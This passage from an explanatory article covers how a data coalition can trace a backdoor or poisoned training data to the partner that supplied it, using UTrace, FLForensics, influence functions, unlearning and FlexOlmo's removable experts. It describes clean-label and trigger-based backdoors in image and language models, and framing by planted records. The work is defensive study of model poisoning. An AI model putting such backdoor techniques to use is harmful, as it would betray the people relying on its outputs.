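$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} I_{i,(j)}$$

where $I_{i,(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score among partner $i$'s records. With $k$ at 32, E scores 0.9 and the others score 0.05. In tests on photographs, 32 worked well for several attacks. Values below 16 could miss relevant records, while very high ones brought back the dilution.

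A record's score does not depend on how many copies of it are in the pool, so UTrace can point to D and E together. For the same reason, it would point to B if B had innocently accepted copies of E's bad records. Only a provenance record could then show where B's copies came from.

UTrace can save the training records' gradients during training, so E cannot block an investigation by claiming to have lost its data. To save space, it keeps only the gradients of the model's last layers and compresses them with random projections, which roughly preserve the similarities. Preparing them under MPC took 374 hours for a small image model on the assumption that the computers follow the protocol, and 1,372 hours with protection against computers that deviate from it. Camel's preparation took about twice as long. UTrace then took under four minutes per traceback on a fast local network, but up to about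 six hours over a simulated long-distance connection.

Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on four datasets covering photographs, clothing images, film reviews and malicious software, usually with ten data owners. They set the threshold for an accusation by training clean models and scoring the owners on ordinary errors, aiming for a 0.1% chance of accusing an innocent owner.

| Attack on photographs | UTrace, 1 guilty owner | UTrace, 4 guilty owners | Unlearning, 1 guilty owner | Unlearning, 4 guilty owners |
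|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a visible trigger | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with inconsistent labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Backdoor that turns each type of image into another | 100% | 78.3% | 78.9% | 18.7% |
| Errors on one subgroup of images | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Backdoor planted with correctly labelled images | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
| Errors on a few chosen images, planted with correctly labelled ones | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |

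*Share of guilty owners that each method accused (the true positive rate)*

UTrace flagged at most 0.15% of innocent owners in these tests, while unlearning flagged up to 2.5%. On film reviews, UTrace identified 81% of the owners behind a backdoor triggered by writing style, compared with 5% for unlearning. For one backdoor in malware detection, the figures were 98% and 6%.

The last two rows of the table are worrying for A to D, because a careful cheat would use correctly labelled records. But a partner's rank can be informative even when its score is too low for an accusation. In the attack on a few chosen images, the owner with the highest score was always guilty, although at most half of the guilty owners had UTrace scores high enough for an accusation. The coalition could use such a ranking to decide whose data to inspect first.

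The low false positive rates may not carry over to a real coalition, because the owners in these tests held nearly identical mixtures of data. If E is the only hospital that treats a rare disease, its records will probably be the closest match for any wrong answer about that disease, whether or not they caused it. The coalition should measure how often each partner comes under suspicion for ordinary errors before it relies on one threshold for all.

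### Federated learning and language models

In federated learning, investigators work with model updates instead of records. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) present FLForensics in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* and describe it as the first traceback method for this setting. The method starts from a misclassified input. They prove that it can tell honest from malicious participants under a formal definition of poisoning, but the proof does not cover attacks outside that definition. FLForensics also worked on five datasets, including against attacks designed to evade it. However, ordinary secure aggregation would prevent any traceback that compares partners' updates.

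The UTrace tests used only small classifiers, but researchers have traced the outputs of much larger language models. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated influence functions for models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they searched only part of the training data. In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched more than 160 billion tokens for the passages that most influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. Computation is therefore no longer a reason to rule out traceback for a coalition's language model. But both teams studied ordinary knowledge and behaviour, so their results do not show how well the methods would find a hidden backdoor, let alone one spread across several contributors' data.

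The Google team also found that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the model's answer. Simple text search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the gradient method was better at finding the influential ones. If the shared model repeats a false claim about a border incident, A to D may easily find an article in E's data that makes the same claim, but they would still have to show that the model learned it from E.

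### When an accused partner is innocent

If a contributor's data rarely causes errors, even an accurate test will usually be wrong when it flags that contributor. Suppose E's data causes one in 1,000 of the wrong answers that the hospitals investigate. The test flags E in 95% of the cases where E's data is the cause and in 1% of the cases where it is not. In 100,000 investigations, E's data causes 100 errors, and the test flags E for 95 of them. It also flags E for 999 of the other 99,900 errors. Only 8.7% of the 1,094 flags are correct.

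In general, if $p$ is the probability of guilt before the test, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{accused})=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

| Probability of guilt before the test | $t$ = 95%, $f$ = 1% | $t$ = 95%, $f$ = 0.1% | $t$ = 24%, $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 49% | 91% | 20% |
| 20% | 96% | 99.6% | 86% |

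*Probability that an accused partner is guilty*

The third column uses UTrace's detection rate for errors on one subgroup when four owners were guilty. A test that misses most guilty partners also makes each accusation less reliable.

With a 1% false positive rate, each honest partner can expect about ten accusations for every 1,000 ordinary errors the coalition investigates. A rule that excluded partners after one accusation would soon exclude all of them.

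The coalition can make accusations far more reliable by first checking whether the error is an ordinary one. A can rerun the model on the misread scan without the white square, then add the square to other scans that show tumours. If the square alone makes the model miss tumours, something in the training data caused this. If each of the five partners is equally likely to have supplied that data, the starting probability for each is 20%, and an accusation is 96% reliable.

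This identifies the cause of the fault, but not whether E intended it. E may run a screening programme for healthy people whose scanners stamp a white square on every image. The model could have learned from these genuine records to associate the square with a clear scan, much as the skin-cancer model learned to rely on rulers.

Repeating the traceback on several misread scans adds little evidence if E stands out because its patients are unusual, since E will then stand out every time. Two accusations would raise the probability of guilt from 0.1% to about 90% only if they were independent.

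### False complaints and grounds for exclusion

Traceback also gives a dishonest partner a new way to harm an honest one. Rose and colleagues assume that whoever reports a fault is honest, and acknowledge that a malicious user could otherwise flood the system with complaints or try to incriminate a particular data owner. If E reports 100 ordinary errors and the test has a 1% false positive rate, it has a 63% chance of accusing C at least once. E could then publicise only that result.

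They suggest cryptographic commitments as a remedy. A receipt linking the scan, the answer and the model would stop E from inventing an answer, but not from choosing or altering a scan so that the model misreads it. The coalition should therefore log every complaint, including those that lead to no finding, and try to reproduce the fault on scans that the complainant did not choose. If the model makes the mistake only on E's scan, C bears little of the blame.

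E could also frame C by passing it poisoned records before training. C would then contribute them in good faith, and the traceback would correctly identify C's dataset as the cause. C's best defence would be a signed record showing that the data came from E.

An accusation should therefore start an investigation, not decide it. UTrace keeps individual records' scores secret because they could reveal who is in the data. With E's consent, or under a clause E has already signed, a neutral auditor could open only E's 32 highest-scoring records and check them against E's commitment. If they are scans of obvious tumours with white squares and "clear" labels, the coalition has evidence that does not depend on the traceback's error rate. If they are ordinary scans from an unusual clinic, E has cleared its name by disclosing only those 32 records.

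The coalition should also retrain a small model with and without the suspect records to confirm that they can cause the fault. A to D would need more evidence to exclude E for deliberate poisoning, such as proof that E altered the records itself or that the fault served an interest E had concealed. Negligence might instead justify inspecting E's future data more closely. The coalition can stop using the suspect records sooner to protect patients, because this requires much less evidence than expelling a partner.

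### Retraining and separate shards

The surest way to remove E's influence is to retrain from scratch without E's records. The new model cannot learn anything from them unless another partner's data includes copies of them or synthetic records that the old model generated. But A to D must supply their data again, which some may have lost or had to delete, and pay for a second training run.

In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, a method of deleting records that takes less computation than retraining from scratch. The trainer splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines the models' answers. To delete a record, the trainer retrains only the model for that record's shard. Each shard is divided into slices, which the trainer adds one at a time, saving a copy of the model after each one. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the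 deleted record was added.

SISA was designed for deleting a few people's records, so a coalition would have to arrange its shards differently. If it mixes a million records at random across five shards, E's records will be in all of them, and removing E means retraining all five models. If each shard contains one partner's data, the coalition can remove E by deleting E's model. SafeNet's voting models already have this structure, and they have the same drawback, which is that each model learns from only one partner.

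A compromise is to train one model in stages, adding A's data first and then B's, C's, D's and E's. Removing E takes no retraining, because the coalition can go back to the copy it saved after D's stage. Removing A means redoing all four later stages. If every partner is equally likely to be at fault, the coalition will redo two stages on average, half of what full retraining would take. Putting the least trusted partner last means that removing it takes the least retraining, but no later training will then weaken whatever it planted.

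### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for federated learning that estimates a participant's influence on the model and subtracts it. Calculating that influence directly takes on the order of $d^3$ steps, where $d$ is the size of the problem, while their method takes on the order of $kd$, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. If $d$ is a million and $k$ is 50, that is roughly 50 million steps instead of a billion billion. The method also changes only the models of participants that hold the deleted data.

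Removing influence by estimate may leave some of it behind. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues say in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* that existing methods either lack formal guarantees or depend on restrictive assumptions. Their alternative continues training on the remaining data while adding random noise, which gradually hides what the deleted records contributed. A to D must supply their data again, but training doesn't have to start from the beginning.

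*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, by Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, proposes using a substitute dataset with similar statistics when the original data is gone. This could help after an honest partner leaves and deletes its records. It looks less suitable for removing a backdoor, because a substitute that matches E's data overall may not contain the few records with the trigger.

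In the usual definition, a method has succeeded if nobody can reliably tell the unlearned model from one that never saw the data. Leaving out a small allowance for rare failures, every possible test must satisfy

$$P(\text{unlearned model gives result } R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{retrained model gives result } R)$$

and the reverse inequality must hold too. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means better unlearning, and at zero the two models are indistinguishable. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, estimate $\varepsilon$ with attacks that try to tell whether a record was in the training data. Suppose such an attack reports traces of E's data in 60% of unlearned models but only 20% of retrained ones. Then $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least 3, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.1. The audit yields only a lower bound, so it can prove that unlearning has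 failed but cannot prove that it has worked. Sarmasarkar and colleagues consider the evaluation of unlearning an open challenge.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites a finding that users cannot tell from a model's parameters whether it has unlearned their data. The paper instead treats verification as a security problem and requires the server to prove cryptographically that it carried out the agreed procedure. Partners would then not have to take the server operator's word that it had removed E's data. But if the agreed procedure removes the data's influence only approximately, a valid proof does not show that the influence is entirely gone.

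All these methods also depend on correct traceback. If the investigators identify D's 300 backdoor records but miss E's, even perfect unlearning of D's data will leave the backdoor in place.

### FlexOlmo's removable experts

In FlexOlmo, a language model by Shi and colleagues, data owners train separate parts and join them later. This avoids unlearning by keeping each owner's influence in its own part. Each layer of the mixture-of-experts model contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each token.

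The owners all start from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters. Each owner copies the model's expert blocks and trains the copy on its own data alongside the original blocks, which stay frozen with the rest of the model. Because every new expert is trained to work with the same public expert, the new experts can also work with each other after the owners combine them. In a smaller version, training the experts without the frozen public one lowered the average score from 44.4 to 38.8.

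For a token that the model represents as a list of numbers $x$, each layer computes

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{Top-}k}\operatorname{softmax}(W_r x)_i\,M_i(x)$$

$M_i$ is expert $i$, and $W_r$ is the router, a table with one row per expert. Multiplying a row by $x$ gives that expert's score. The model uses the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the public expert scores 2, A's scores 1 and E's scores 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the coalition then deletes E's expert and its row of the router, the other two weights become 73% and 27%, and E's data no longer affects the calculation.

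This guarantee is weaker if the developers take the optional step of tuning the whole router after joining the experts. The tuning uses public text that resembles the owners' data, and it adjusts the other rows while E's expert is present. A coalition that wants to remove every trace of E would need to repeat the tuning without E or skip it from the start. In the full model, skipping it lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

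Shi and colleagues combined the public expert with seven others, trained on subjects such as news, mathematics and computer code. They report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. The plain average of the benchmark scores rose less, from 42.4 to 52.4, or about 24%, and roughly half of that increase came from mathematics and coding. In a smaller version with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. A comparable model trained on the pooled data scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much, so keeping the data apart does not seem to reduce quality much.

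Leaving an expert out takes no training, but the model loses what that expert contributed. Without the news expert, FlexOlmo got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. If the five hospitals removed E's expert, their model could lose the ability to recognise E's rare disease. The design also increases the computation needed for every answer. A version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters.

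An expert is also hard to recall once shared. If E withdraws, A to D can delete E's expert from their copies, but E cannot check that they have. Sharing an expert instead of records does not prevent all leakage either. Shi and colleagues could extract 0.7% of the sampled mathematics documents almost word for word from a model that included the mathematics expert, compared with 0.1% from a model not trained on those documents.

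Shi and colleagues do not test what happens if an owner trains its expert to misbehave. E trains its own row of the router, which influences how often the model uses E's expert. On some tokens that expert may have most of the weight, because nothing in the design limits it to a one-fifth share. The router also tends to send each subject to the expert trained on it, so a slanted expert could answer most of the questions about E's border.

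Once somebody notices a fault, though, FlexOlmo makes it much easier to trace. Five partners' experts allow only 32 combinations, including the public model alone, and none requires training. Testing them all would also reveal a fault that D and E share, since it would disappear only when both experts were left out. The coalition could remove E's expert as soon as it suspected E, and restore it unchanged if E turned out not to have caused the fault.
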